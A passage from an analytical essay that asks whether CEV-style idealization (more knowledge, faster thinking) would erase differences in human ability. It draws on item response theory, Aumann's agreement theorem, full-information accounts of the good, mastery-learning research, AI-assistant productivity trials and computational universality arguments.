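On a problem of difficulty 0, a person of ability 0 succeeds with probability 0.50 and a person of ability 1 with probability 0.73, a difference of 0.23. Suppose idealization adds 4 to both abilities. On the same problem, the two people now succeed with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, a difference of about 0.01. But on a problem of difficulty 4, the probabilities are again 0.50 and 0.73, a difference of 0.23.

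The gap in success is also small on problems that are far too hard for both people. At difficulty 9, the improved pair would succeed about 1 and 2 percent of the time. Their gap is widest at difficulty 4.5, midway between their abilities, whereas before the improvement it was widest at 0.5. Adding 4 to everyone's ability shifts the range of problems that separates people to higher difficulties without narrowing it.

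Much the same happens with school pass rates. Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, explain that the difference between two groups' pass rates is largest when the pass mark lies midway between their most common scores, and shrinks towards zero when the mark is very high or very low. A school system could therefore make a gap in pass rates look smaller by lowering the pass mark, without any change in what students know.

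In the Rasch model, the ratio between two people's odds of success is the same on every problem. The odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. If two people's abilities are one unit apart, the abler person's odds are always about 2.7 times the other's, because difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Adding 4 to both abilities does not change this ratio. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) relies on the ratio's independence from difficulty to compare how well an AI model answers the same questions in different languages.

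So if the two people's errors are independent and exactly one of them gets a problem right, it is the abler person 73 percent of the time. This holds before and after the improvement, and on both easy and hard problems. The improvement changes how often this happens. On the problem of difficulty 0, exactly one of them is right half the time before the improvement and about 2 percent of the time afterwards. Idealization would leave far fewer cases in which one of them might defer to the other, but in those cases the weaker person would have as much reason as before to trust the abler one.

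In the Rasch model, the same improvement can also be described as adding or multiplying, depending on the scale. Adding 4 to a person's ability multiplies their odds of solving any problem by about 55. If two people whose abilities differ by 1 start with odds of 1 and 2.7 on a standard problem, adding 4 to each ability raises those odds to about 55 and 148. The difference between them stays at 1 on Rasch's scale, but it grows from 1.7 to about 94 if ability is recorded as odds.

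These results depend on the model being simple. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* also fits two more flexible versions. One allows some problems to separate people more sharply than others. If a problem of difficulty 0 were three times as sharp, the original gap of 0.23 would be 0.45. The other version also allows for guessing. If anyone could get a quarter of the answers right by luck, the gap of 0.23 would shrink to 0.17. All three versions use a single ability for each person, but real people may be strong in reasoning and weak in memory, so which of two people is abler may depend on the problem.

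### Which questions the improved people would face

If the Rasch model is even roughly right, raising everyone's ability by the same amount could make people perform about equally well on all of today's questions while leaving the gaps on harder ones as large as before. Whether that matters depends on what the extrapolated population has to decide.

Some of CEV's questions, such as whether to stop a plague, would be as difficult after idealization as before. Yudkowsky describes part of CEV's work as "emergency first aid" and guesses that people's wishes are more likely to converge when the need is more obvious. On questions like this, nearly everyone would reach the right answer, even if their abilities were far apart at the start.

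But he also wants the starting procedure to work well enough "to answer extremely complex questions", including what should replace it. The possible replacements would be whatever constitutions or machines the improved people could devise, so they would probably grow more complex as those people became abler. A committee of much abler people might struggle to compare two designs for a superintelligence as much as a committee of ordinary adults might struggle to compare two tax systems. If difficulty and everyone's ability both rise by 4, the gap in success stays at 0.23.

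Yudkowsky hopes for a future with few enough rules that people can learn and understand them all in a reasonable time. This would make the rules easier to follow, but it might not make them easier to choose. Most people can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but players still differ greatly in skill after decades of study.

Chess also shows how equal gains in ability can have no levelling effect. The difficulty of a game depends mostly on the opponent. If a player's chance of winning depends on their ability minus the opponent's, adding the same amount to both abilities leaves that chance unchanged. Bargaining over a fixed stock of resources might work this way, because each side's improved arguments would meet equally improved replies.

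The population would have some control over this because it could choose which questions to decide. It might settle those that nearly everyone could answer and postpone the rest. But it would first have to judge which questions could safely wait, and that might itself be a hard question.

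## Knowing more: what equal information levels and what it leaves

The first of CEV's four improvements is that people would know more. Under Arbital's wording, they would know everything the AI knew, so two doctors could not disagree about a patient because only one had seen the scan. But doctors who have seen the same scan still disagree, and some are right more often than others.

### Two reasons to trust an expert

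Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes two kinds of expert by why we trust them. A database expert has more information than we do, while an analyst expert is better at working out what the information shows.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, draws much the same line with a weather forecaster. She has all of Elga's information about the weather and more, and she forms sensible opinions from it, so if her probability for rain is 60 percent, his should be too. If she is dead drunk, she still has the information, but he should no longer trust what she makes of it. In another version she is sober but does not know that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. Her probability for rain is 5 percent, which is too low, and he should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. As a formula, with *H* for rain, *P*′ for the forecaster's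 probabilities and *X* for whatever Elga knows and she doesn't:

P(H | the forecaster has P′) = P′(H | X)

If everyone in the extrapolated population had the same information, *X* would be empty and the right-hand side would be P′(H). Anyone who still had reason to follow the forecaster would be relying only on her judgment. Shared knowledge therefore eliminates database experts but doesn't affect analyst experts.

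Elga also describes two friends who study the same crime statistics and sociological reports to find out whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. They reach opposite conclusions, although they have the same relevant evidence. He argues that if they regard each other as equally good at evaluating such claims, they should give both assessments equal weight. That advice depends on their being equally good, and sharing the reports does not make them so. Knowing more deals with only one source of human error. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, traces some mistakes to incomplete information and others to what people do with the information they have.

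Sharing information can even widen a gap in accuracy. Suppose two doctors answer yes-or-no questions that require both the relevant facts and correct reasoning. A doctor who lacks either one guesses and is right half the time. One doctor reasons correctly in 90 percent of cases and the other in 60 percent. If each has the facts in half of all cases, they are right 72.5 and 65 percent of the time. If both always have the facts, they are right 95 and 80 percent of the time, so the gap doubles from 7.5 to 15 percentage points.

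Full information would instead narrow the gap if the better reasoner had also been better informed. If the better reasoner had the facts in 90 percent of cases and the weaker one in 50 percent, they would start at 90.5 and 65 percent, and full information would cut the difference from 25.5 points to 15. The effect therefore depends on what people knew beforehand. Full information seems more likely to widen the gap on a question like how to design a safe superintelligence, because nearly everyone now knows very little about it and the facts would give the better reasoners something to reason about.

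All of this treats information as raw evidence. A superintelligence would also know the results of its own analysis, so people who knew everything it knew would know those results too and wouldn't need an analyst to work them out. If it had worked out that a certain constitution would collapse within two centuries, Fred, Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer, would know this as surely as any political scientist.

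But Fred might know it only in the way that most people know that smoking causes cancer, without being able to assess the studies. He would then be relying on the AI's judgment, and the conclusion would help him little if someone proposed a slightly different constitution. The AI also can't settle everything beforehand. CEV consults people's wishes to guide the AI, so it would be circular to tell people what the AI thinks they should want and then ask them what they want.

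### What the agreement theorem assumes

The economist and mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person starts from, and a posterior is the probability they reach after learning something. A posterior is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The theorem is sometimes taken to mean that reasonable people who talk for long enough must end up agreeing.

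The proof also requires ideal reasoning. Both people must revise their probabilities exactly by the rules of probability and learn only true things, and whenever they know something, they must know that they know it. Each must be certain that the other reasons this way.

An example shows how much the reasoning contributes. A diamond is equally likely to be in any of nine numbered boxes, and boxes 3 and 4 are red. Ann learns whether the diamond is in boxes 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9. Ben learns whether it is in boxes 1 to 4, boxes 5 to 8 or box 9. Each knows how the boxes are grouped for the other. The diamond is in fact in box 1, and they take turns announcing how likely they think it is to be in a red box.

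Ann has learned that the diamond is in boxes 1 to 3, one of which is red, so she says one third. Ben has learned that it is in boxes 1 to 4, two of which are red, so he says one half. Ann now knows that Ben's group is 1 to 4, since he would have said zero otherwise, but this rules out none of her boxes, so she says one third again. Ben learns from her repetition that her group is not 4 to 6, because she would then have worked out that the diamond was in box 4 and said that it was certainly in a red box. He rules out box 4 and says one third as well.

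John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that exchanges like this always end in agreement when there are finitely many possibilities. But the agreement depends on Ben seeing what Ann's repetition means. If he misses it, he will keep saying one half and she will keep saying one third indefinitely, even though they had the same prior and each hears everything the other says.

Ann could help by telling Ben that the diamond is in one of boxes 1 to 3. The remaining inference is easy enough that he would get it right. Pooling the evidence would help him much less if the evidence were ten thousand case reports that weakly supported different conclusions.

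The common prior also removes differences in judgment. It assigns a probability to every claim given any evidence that might turn up, so it is in effect a complete plan for reacting to evidence. If Ann and Ben have the same plan and follow it without error, they differ only in the evidence they have. Under Aumann's theorem, such people will not knowingly disagree. But the theorem assumes that the reasoners are already equal, so it cannot show that knowing more would make unequal reasoners equal.

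Of the theorem's conditions, flawless reasoning does the most to remove differences in capability. Two people who reason flawlessly from different priors may disagree permanently, for instance because one starts out more suspicious of strangers, and it may be impossible to say that either is less capable. If they share a prior but only one can carry out the reasoning, that person is plainly the better guide. Common knowledge of opinions lets people who are already equal reach agreement without exchanging their evidence, but it does not reduce differences in capability.

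Agreement of this sort also doesn't mean that people have the same information. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin in private and are asked how likely it is that the two coins match. Each says one half, whatever their own coin shows, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other's opinions. If they told each other what they had seen, they would both know whether the coins match.

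*Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* explains objective chances as the beliefs of an ideal reasoner who is as fully informed as possible and makes every inference that the information warrants, and no others. CEV's phrase "knew more" covers only the first condition, information. Even both conditions together might not determine a single answer, since the knowable facts and the valid rules of inference could leave some probabilities open.

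### The capacity to understand

Philosophers who define a person's good as what that person would want if fully informed have faced the same gap between having information and being able to use it. Shemmer (2011) shows in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* how they have tried to close this gap by adding one requirement after another.

The simplest theory holds that something is good for a person if they desire it. This fails for someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so the theory has to be based on what they would want if they knew the consequences. They arguably also need to know about the alternatives. Because a person could have all this information and be unable to take it in, full-information theories also require the capacity to understand it, a requirement Shemmer finds in the work of W. D. Falk. Even that may not be enough to choose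 between two films, because people also need to know how each film would affect them, which they learn only by watching. In the resulting theory, something is good for a person if they would desire it given full information about every life open to them, the capacity to understand that information, experience of all those lives, and skill at choosing means to their ends.

The requirement of understanding changes people's abilities as well as their knowledge. Shemmer's fully informed self, for example, has "increased intellectual capacities". Suppose the information includes a proof that only a dozen living mathematicians can follow. Everyone would then have to be able to follow it, including people who found long division difficult. Nearly all of today's differences in comprehension lie below that level, so the requirement would remove them. Shemmer does not discuss gaps between people, but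 this follows from requiring everyone to understand the same very difficult material.

In the terms used earlier, this is a threshold, set at the ability to understand the information. Two people may both be able to follow a proof that only one of them could have discovered. The abler person would have no advantage on matters the information covered, but might keep a large one on new problems, such as inventing an alternative to CEV.

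The threshold would also differ between people if they were given different information. In Shemmer's version, each person learns about the lives available to them. Someone who could have a career in mathematics would need to understand mathematics, while someone without that option might need to understand much less. Arbital's wording doesn't vary the information by person, so the same very high threshold would apply to everyone.

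Shemmer reports an objection to raising people's capacities this far. An uneducated labourer's fully informed self has learned mathematics and enjoyed proving difficult theorems. This self would like to spend the day on a hard problem, but we can infer very little from that about what would be good for the labourer. Railton answers by asking what the improved self would want the actual person to want. This protects the labourer from bad advice but leaves the improved self just as able.

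Another response is to drop the extra capacity. Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, suggests that "full information" could mean everything a person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. The labourer would then learn as much as their mind could hold, and a mathematician would learn much more. This avoids giving anyone greater intelligence, but it preserves the gap in capability and adds a gap in knowledge. A full-information theory apparently can't both keep people's abilities as they are and give everyone the same knowledge.

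Shemmer offers a partial way around this, though he introduces it for another purpose. He holds that a fully informed self should not give advice that the actual person could never reasonably accept. But that person doesn't need to understand the justification, as long as someone they have good reason to trust could. A labourer could accept advice about a pension, for example, if a knowledgeable friend could check it. This makes idealized advice compatible with unequal understanding, but only by letting people rely on someone else's understanding.

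Differences that remain among fully informed people are not necessarily differences in ability. In one of Shemmer's examples, a fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that is consistent with the information but does not follow from it. Another fully informed person might reasonably remain an unbeliever. Neither has missed a fact or made a mistake, and neither has a reason to defer to the other.

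### Imagining other lives

Hall's distinction is harder to apply to knowledge of what a life would be like. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes an ideal behind full-information theories, a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could survey all their possible lives and see how each would look to the person living it. Norlin, reviewing her article, explains that such theories require people to understand their options imaginatively as well as intellectually.

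His example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. She could learn as a plain fact that this makes them uncomfortable, but she would have to empathize with them to grasp how uncomfortable, and she may be unable to. That information is available only to people who can empathize, so two people could be given the same description of the friends' feelings and come away knowing different things. Telling everyone the same facts would therefore leave imaginative people better informed as well as better at judging.

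An idealization could correct this by giving everyone the imagination that the knowledge requires, which would equalize a part of capability that intelligence tests barely measure. Rosati first objects that the person may then have little reason to care what the improved self wants. If the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of her would want. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary chocolate-loving self would order the chocolate pie.

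Her second objection is that the improved self may be impossible. A person who chooses between licorice and peach ice cream stays the same person either way. But someone who decides whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stubbornly blind to them is, Norlin explains, deciding which sensibilities to develop, and most people could fully appreciate either life only if they already had the right character for it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character to suit each, and might have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Shemmer attributes a version of this worry to both Rosati and David Sobel, that fully experiencing an event from one point of view excludes experiencing it from a conflicting one.

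Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. That seems fair, since people sometimes come to appreciate ways of life that once repelled them. But the problems matter even if the adviser is possible. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's argument that the limitations full information removes play a fundamental part in our capacity to value things as we do. If Sobel is right, an idealization that made everyone equally good at imagining every life would also weaken many of the attachments that made them want different lives.

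CEV could use a lower threshold. Perhaps people need only enough imagination to understand how a proposed future would affect others, not the experience of every life they might have led. People with unusual insight into others would then keep some of their advantage above that threshold.

### Bringing a whole class to the same level

Schools have often tried to bring pupils of unequal ability to the same level of knowledge, though no experiment has given people a superintelligence's knowledge. The best-known attempt is mastery learning, which the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom proposed in 1968. A teacher divides a course into short units and tests the class after each. Pupils who score below a high pass mark, often 80 or 90 percent, get extra teaching and take another test before the class moves on.

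In *Human Characteristics and School Learning* (1976), Bloom argued that under favourable conditions most students become very similar in learning ability, learning speed and motivation to learn more. He had earlier asked, in the title of an article, whether individual differences in school learning were heading for a vanishing point. He reasoned that pupils fall behind largely because they start each unit without having understood the last one, so if everyone mastered the first unit, slower pupils would need less extra help with the second and still less with the third.

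Arlin (1984), in *Time, Equality, and Mastery Learning*, replied that mastery learning makes achievement equal by giving pupils unequal time. While slower pupils go over a unit again, faster ones either wait, so that equality comes partly from holding them back, or move on to other material, so that they learn more than the others and the gap reopens there. This problem would be temporary if slower pupils sped up as Bloom expected, but Arlin did not find good evidence that differences in learning speed were disappearing.

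Slavin (1987), in *Mastery Learning Reconsidered*, examined studies in which whole classes had used the method for at least four weeks. He found essentially no evidence that it raised scores on standardized tests. Its effects on tests written by the experimenters were usually positive but moderate, with little sign that they lasted. Tests written for an experiment tend to cover only what the pupils have been taught, while standardized tests also reward covering more of the subject, and a class that spends longer on each unit covers fewer units.

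A later meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Mastery Learning Programs* (Kulik, Kulik and Bangert-Drowns, 1990), was more favourable. It pooled 108 controlled evaluations and found that mastery programmes raised examination results by about half a standard deviation on average. Weaker students appeared to gain most, which is some evidence of levelling. The programmes could also increase the time students spent on their work. Slavin had reviewed only longer classroom studies, while the larger meta-analysis included many self-paced college courses, so the two reviews contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

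This research makes it plausible that good teaching narrows gaps in the material taught, but it gives little support to Bloom's stronger hope that the learners themselves become alike. An AI modelling an extrapolated person could include any number of extra lessons, so Arlin's objection about the resources they require would carry little weight. But differences in learning speed would still matter whenever the improved people met something new.

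### Giving everyone the same assistant

Pupils in a mastery classroom have to learn the material, but an AI assistant can supply knowledge when someone needs it, which is closer to suddenly having a machine's knowledge. Several studies have compared how much people of different skill levels gain from the same assistant. Most used language models from before 2025, which were much weaker than the best models of 2026.

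The early results mostly showed levelling. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and short reports, and offered ChatGPT to a random half of them. Those offered it took 40 percent less time, and the graded quality of their work was 18 percent higher. People who had done badly on a first task without help gained more than those who had done well, so the gap between them narrowed.

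*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a larger trial with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants in the lower half on an initial assessment improved by 43 percent and those in the upper half by 17 percent. Graders in both studies used fixed scales, which left the strongest people less room to improve and may explain some of the levelling.

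The researchers in the consultants' trial designed another task so that GPT-4 would give a plausible wrong answer unless the user noticed a clue in some interview notes. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the task right than those without it. GPT-4 gave all its users the same material, and their success depended on seeing that the material was mistaken.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied real jobs over a longer period. A software company gradually gave its customer-support agents an assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. The study compared agents who had the tool with those still waiting for it, but it was not a randomized trial. Across more than 5,000 agents, problems solved per hour rose by about 15 percent. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained roughly 30 percent. The most skilled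 and experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

The company's assistant had learned from past conversations, including which ones had gone well. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that it passed the best agents' habits on to the others, and they found that the weaker agents' messages came to resemble those of the stronger ones. That would explain why the best agents gained so little, since they already followed most of its advice. In Hall's terms, the tool did some of the analysis as well as supplying information, because it identified the kind of problem a customer had and proposed what to say.

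Otis and colleagues found the opposite pattern among small businesses in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, first released in 2023, they randomly gave some of 640 entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 mentor through WhatsApp and gave the rest a standard business guide. Over about five months, the mentor had no effect on average performance. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained 15 to 20 percent, depending on the version of the paper, while those who had been doing badly lost 8 to 10 percent.

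Otis and colleagues first thought that the weaker entrepreneurs had asked for help with harder problems. Their later analysis placed more emphasis on which advice people chose to follow and how they carried it out. This later explanation fits the doctors in the earlier example, who drew different conclusions from the same facts. An assistant can list ten ways to raise a shop's profits, but the owner still has to judge which of them suit the shop. Both explanations come from exploratory analysis, so they are less well supported than the divergence itself.

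The assistant seems to narrow the gap between people when it can finish the task for them, and to favour the abler ones when they have to choose among its suggestions without quick feedback. A support agent can often send a good suggested reply as it stands, and finds out within minutes whether it solved the customer's problem. A shopkeeper who cuts prices may wait months to learn whether that was a mistake. This hypothesis fits the trials, but none of them tested it directly, and they differ in many other ways, including the country, the kind of work and the length of the study.

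*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, provides some indirect support. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people alone did better than it, and adding people tended to hurt when the AI alone did better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can tell which of the AI's answers to accept, while people who are bad at it sometimes overrule the AI when it is right.

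An experiment at Procter & Gamble came closest to separating knowledge from judgment. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. Technical staff working without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they had the assistant. Individuals with AI also did about as well as pairs without it. The assistant had supplied knowledge of the other group's field that each group lacked, and shared information should remove this kind of difference.

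### When the assistant is taken away

If a tool narrows the gap in ability between people only while they use it, they haven't acquired the ability themselves. This could matter even in an extrapolation, where nobody would take the AI's knowledge away. If improved people were equal only because they all repeated the AI's answers, their agreement would add nothing to those answers.

The customer-support study offers some encouragement. During the assistant's occasional outages, agents who had been using it still dealt with customers faster than before they had it. The benefit was larger for agents who had used the tool longer, and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. They had apparently learned from seeing good replies hundreds of times next to the problems they solved.

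Students in Turkey fared worse. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students got different kinds of help with mathematics practice problems. Those who used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than students who practised without AI, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers. They scored 127 percent higher in practice than the students without AI, and about the same on the exam.

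Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, then tested their understanding of it. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on the test, compared with 67 percent for those without. Among those with the assistant, developers who asked it to explain things tended to understand more afterwards than those who let it write the code.

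## Thinking faster and longer: whether time makes up for ability

CEV's second improvement is that people would think faster. One programmer may need a month to understand a library that a colleague learns in a day. If a month of thought took no time, the slower programmer would end up knowing the library just as well. But some people might never understand it, however long they spent.

### Two meanings of "faster"

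A person who thinks faster, in the plain sense, has the same thoughts in less time. At a thousand times normal speed, a person would do almost three years of thinking in a day. Extra speed and extra time are therefore equivalent for a question that can wait, but they differ when the answer depends on events in the world. In Joseph Walker's interview *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch, a physicist, and Pinker, a psychologist, agreed that thinking faster can't speed up a clinical trial.

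Running a mind faster without changing its design can only close gaps that more time would close. Yudkowsky's wider sense of "faster", which includes more computing power and more neurons, could also change which thoughts a person can have. Extra neurons might supply whatever the weaker person lacks, or they might add the same amount to two unequal minds and preserve the difference between them.

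### The old computer and the new one

The argument that extra time makes up for differences in ability comes from computer science. A computer that can perform a small set of basic operations can, with enough memory, do any calculation that any other computer can do. Computer scientists call this Turing completeness. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), Egan, a science-fiction writer, illustrates it with two of his own computers. His 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, apart from responding to events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something broadly similar is true of minds. If so, we could come to understand what aliens a billion years ahead of us know, with "enough patience, and a very large notebook".

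People sometimes attribute this comparison to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, but in *The Singularity Is Far* he makes a similar argument without the two machines. Finite automata, the simplest model computers, are less powerful than Turing machines, but no machines are above Turing machines by a similar margin. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though some do it slowly. Aaronson concludes that we could follow a being who thought ten thousand times as fast as we do, but only in extreme slow motion. An hour of its thinking would take one of us about five years of full-time work.

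Egan and Aaronson compared people with aliens and machines, but their argument should apply more easily to two people, whose minds have far more in common. If all human minds are above the threshold, people differ only in speed, memory and what they have learned. Anyone could then understand whatever anyone else could, if everyone had the same speed and a large enough notebook.

### Deutsch's version

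David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing and the physicist in Walker's interview, gives a more detailed version. In *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans, and he divided his answer into hardware and software.

Deutsch holds that a brain can run any program, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology could raise both to match any other entity in the universe. To people who think certain ideas need a special part of the brain, he replies that a device could compute the signals that part would have sent and send them instead. His argument therefore depends on Yudkowsky's wider sense of "faster" as well as on pure speed.

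Patel objected that more than a fifth of Americans in a national literacy survey scored at the lowest level, where people can't total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing, or have invented it. Deutsch answered that a group that large can't have defective hardware. He said they lack the software, meaning the concepts and habits the task requires. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Deutsch's relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

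If Deutsch is right, extra time would help these people only if they spent it learning the concepts they lack. He imagines someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear instead of logic, and who would have to learn much more than a new language to understand quantum computers. If that person kept thinking in the same terms for a thousand years, they might only elaborate their ideas about honour. Deutsch similarly told Walker that a universal computer can do anything with the right program, but has almost none of the necessary knowledge built in.

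Patel also cited the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart, which he said correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that an unidentified trait might lead different parents to treat both twins alike, which is possible, but he offered no evidence for it. Still, the twin studies don't show whether more time would make up for differences in ability. Pinker, the psychologist in Walker's interview, explains that heritability measures how much of the variation within a particular sample of people is due to genetic differences. IQ tests usually last an hour or two, so a gap in scores could be largely genetic and still disappear if everyone had a century.

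### Following steps without understanding them

In *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, an online discussion from 2011, one participant describes people who could learn to carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine by hand but could never learn linear algebra. This participant also thinks a chimpanzee with unlimited paper could simulate a human brain, but doesn't find that impressive. Another points out that a person with enough pencils can execute any program without understanding what it does.

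Suppose Fred, the hunter-gatherer, tries to catch up with the engineer by simulating the engineer's brain on paper. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. If Fred updated one neuron every second, he would need about 2,700 years to update each of them once. After an immense number of rounds, his notebooks would contain the engineer's opinion on how to write a safe AI, but Fred might still have no opinion. CEV depends on what Fred would want, so the simulation would not help. The levelling argument has to show that people could understand the same things, not just that they could carry out the same steps.

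Working memory is the most obvious obstacle. A reader of the Egan interview commented that grasping a complex relationship means holding enough of it in mind at once. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain tested this limit by asking people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one factor depended on others. For example, how much people prefer fresh cake to frozen might depend on the flavour, and the effect of flavour might depend on whether the cake was iced. Accuracy fell sharply between three factors and four, and was no better than chance at five. The information was already on the graph, so a notebook would not obviously have helped.

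Notes do help with many other tasks. A participant in *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* argues that ink on paper acts as extra memory and attention. Someone who can get reliably from one equation to the next can follow a proof of any length, even if they can hold only a few equations in mind. But this takes a minimum of skill with symbols, which some people may lack. If so, unlimited time would divide people more sharply than they are divided now, into those who could eventually follow anything and those who couldn't.

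People also get around the limit by treating several things as one. An experienced chess player sees a castled king as a single pattern, while a beginner sees a king, a rook and some pawns. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: Universality of Human Intelligence* that the systems people can break into manageable pieces are "a tiny subset" of those that have some regular structure. He didn't estimate how many of the systems people care about fall outside that subset.

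Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complex Novelty*, rejects universality outright. He thinks some insights require a large enough and well enough designed brain, and that human brains are not the best possible. Four years earlier, he had included extra neurons in "thought faster", which makes sense if some ideas can't be reached through speed alone.

People may also differ in patience. Egan assumes that everyone has enough of it, but a participant in the 2011 discussion could see no difference between lacking the attention span for a theory and lacking the intelligence for it. If two people each had a thousand years to think, they would not benefit equally if one gave up after a week.

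### Ramanujan and the houses

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, faced a similar question while looking for ways people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. In one scheme, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of themselves, who can split them again. No copy thinks for long, but together they can do an enormous amount of explicit reasoning, much like one person with unlimited time and a notebook.

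The scheme is safe only if the copies together have all the useful information that the AI has. Christiano called this property ascription universality. Suppose the system of copies estimates some quantity *X*, such as next year's harvest, at *x*, and the AI estimates it at *y*. The system dominates the AI if an observer who knows both estimates still expects *X* to be about *x*. The system is universal if it dominates every computation up to a certain complexity, under any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to that computation. Christiano allows the system somewhat more resources than the computation it has to match.

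Saying that one person dominates another is close to saying that there is no reason to defer to the second. If a slower thinker with a hundred years dominated an abler one with a single year, an observer who had heard the slower thinker's answer would gain nothing from hearing the abler one's. Christiano's definition depends on who the observer is, so two observers could disagree about whether the slower thinker dominated.

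Alex Zhu asked whether the scheme could match a mathematician like Srinivasa Ramanujan, famous for sudden flashes of insight. Zhu accepted that explicit reasoning can check Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have verified most of them. He saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

In one of his best-known feats, Ramanujan solved a magazine puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The goal was to find the house for which the numbers on one side add up to the same total as the numbers on the other. Ramanujan at once dictated a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length.

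A reply to Zhu argued that this was less mysterious than it looks. If the street has *n* houses and the special one is number *x*, the two totals are equal when

x² = n(n + 1)/2, which rearranges to (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1.

This is a form of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. Someone with enough experience might see the connection within a minute. The reply also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and became convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. If so, a slower person could in principle retrace those steps. Another reply was less hopeful, because figuring out how an unfamiliar method works might take vastly more effort than using it.

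The puzzle also shows when time can replace insight. Someone who had never heard of Pell's equation could test all 451 possible streets and find the answer, house 204 in a street of 288. The streets that work have 1, 8, 49, 288 and 1,681 houses, and from 288 onwards each is a little under six times as long as the one before. Testing every length at one per second would take about 16 million years to reach the twentieth. A person who knew the rule could find it in minutes by repeatedly multiplying the latest length by six, subtracting the one before it and adding two. A patient person might notice that rule after finding the first few streets by trial, so time can sometimes lead to insight.

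### When the work grows faster than the time

Deutsch himself told Patel that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. His example was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. On problems like this, a person with slightly worse judgment can need vastly more time.

Suppose two people are planning a sequence of decisions. At each step, the more capable person sees which two options deserve attention, while the other has to consider three. A plan of *d* steps takes the first person 2^*d* checks and the second 3^*d*. The weaker person therefore needs about 3,300 times as long for a plan of 20 steps, and about 11 million times as long for 40 steps. No fixed multiple of time is enough for plans of every length, unlike in the earlier example of repeated tries, where the weaker person always needed about 3.4 times as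 many.

Making both people faster would widen the gap in how far ahead they can plan. With time for a million checks, the weaker person can plan about 13 steps ahead and the more capable one about 20. If both become ten thousand times faster, they can plan about 21 and 33 steps ahead. The gap grows from 7 steps to 12, although the ratio stays the same. Arbital's wording sets everyone's speed at the AI's level, which would have the same effect on any two people who started out equally fast but unequal in judgment.

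Trial and error also requires a way to recognize success. Anyone can confirm that house 204 is the right answer by adding up the numbers, but no such check exists for a new constitution.

### Understanding an idea and discovering it

Checking that house 204 works is much easier than inventing the continued fraction. A reader commenting on the Egan interview made the same point about Einstein, who explained his theories to people who could never have thought of them. Egan's claim is only about understanding, because the aliens in his example explain what they know. Deutsch said yes when Patel asked whether people with very poor literacy could come to understand quantum computing, but he gave no such plain answer about whether they could have created it.

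The reader who mentioned Einstein also compared two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. On the same hardware, Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger, which corresponds to scoring roughly ten points for every one its opponent scores. Rybka was stronger because it made better use of the same speed and memory.

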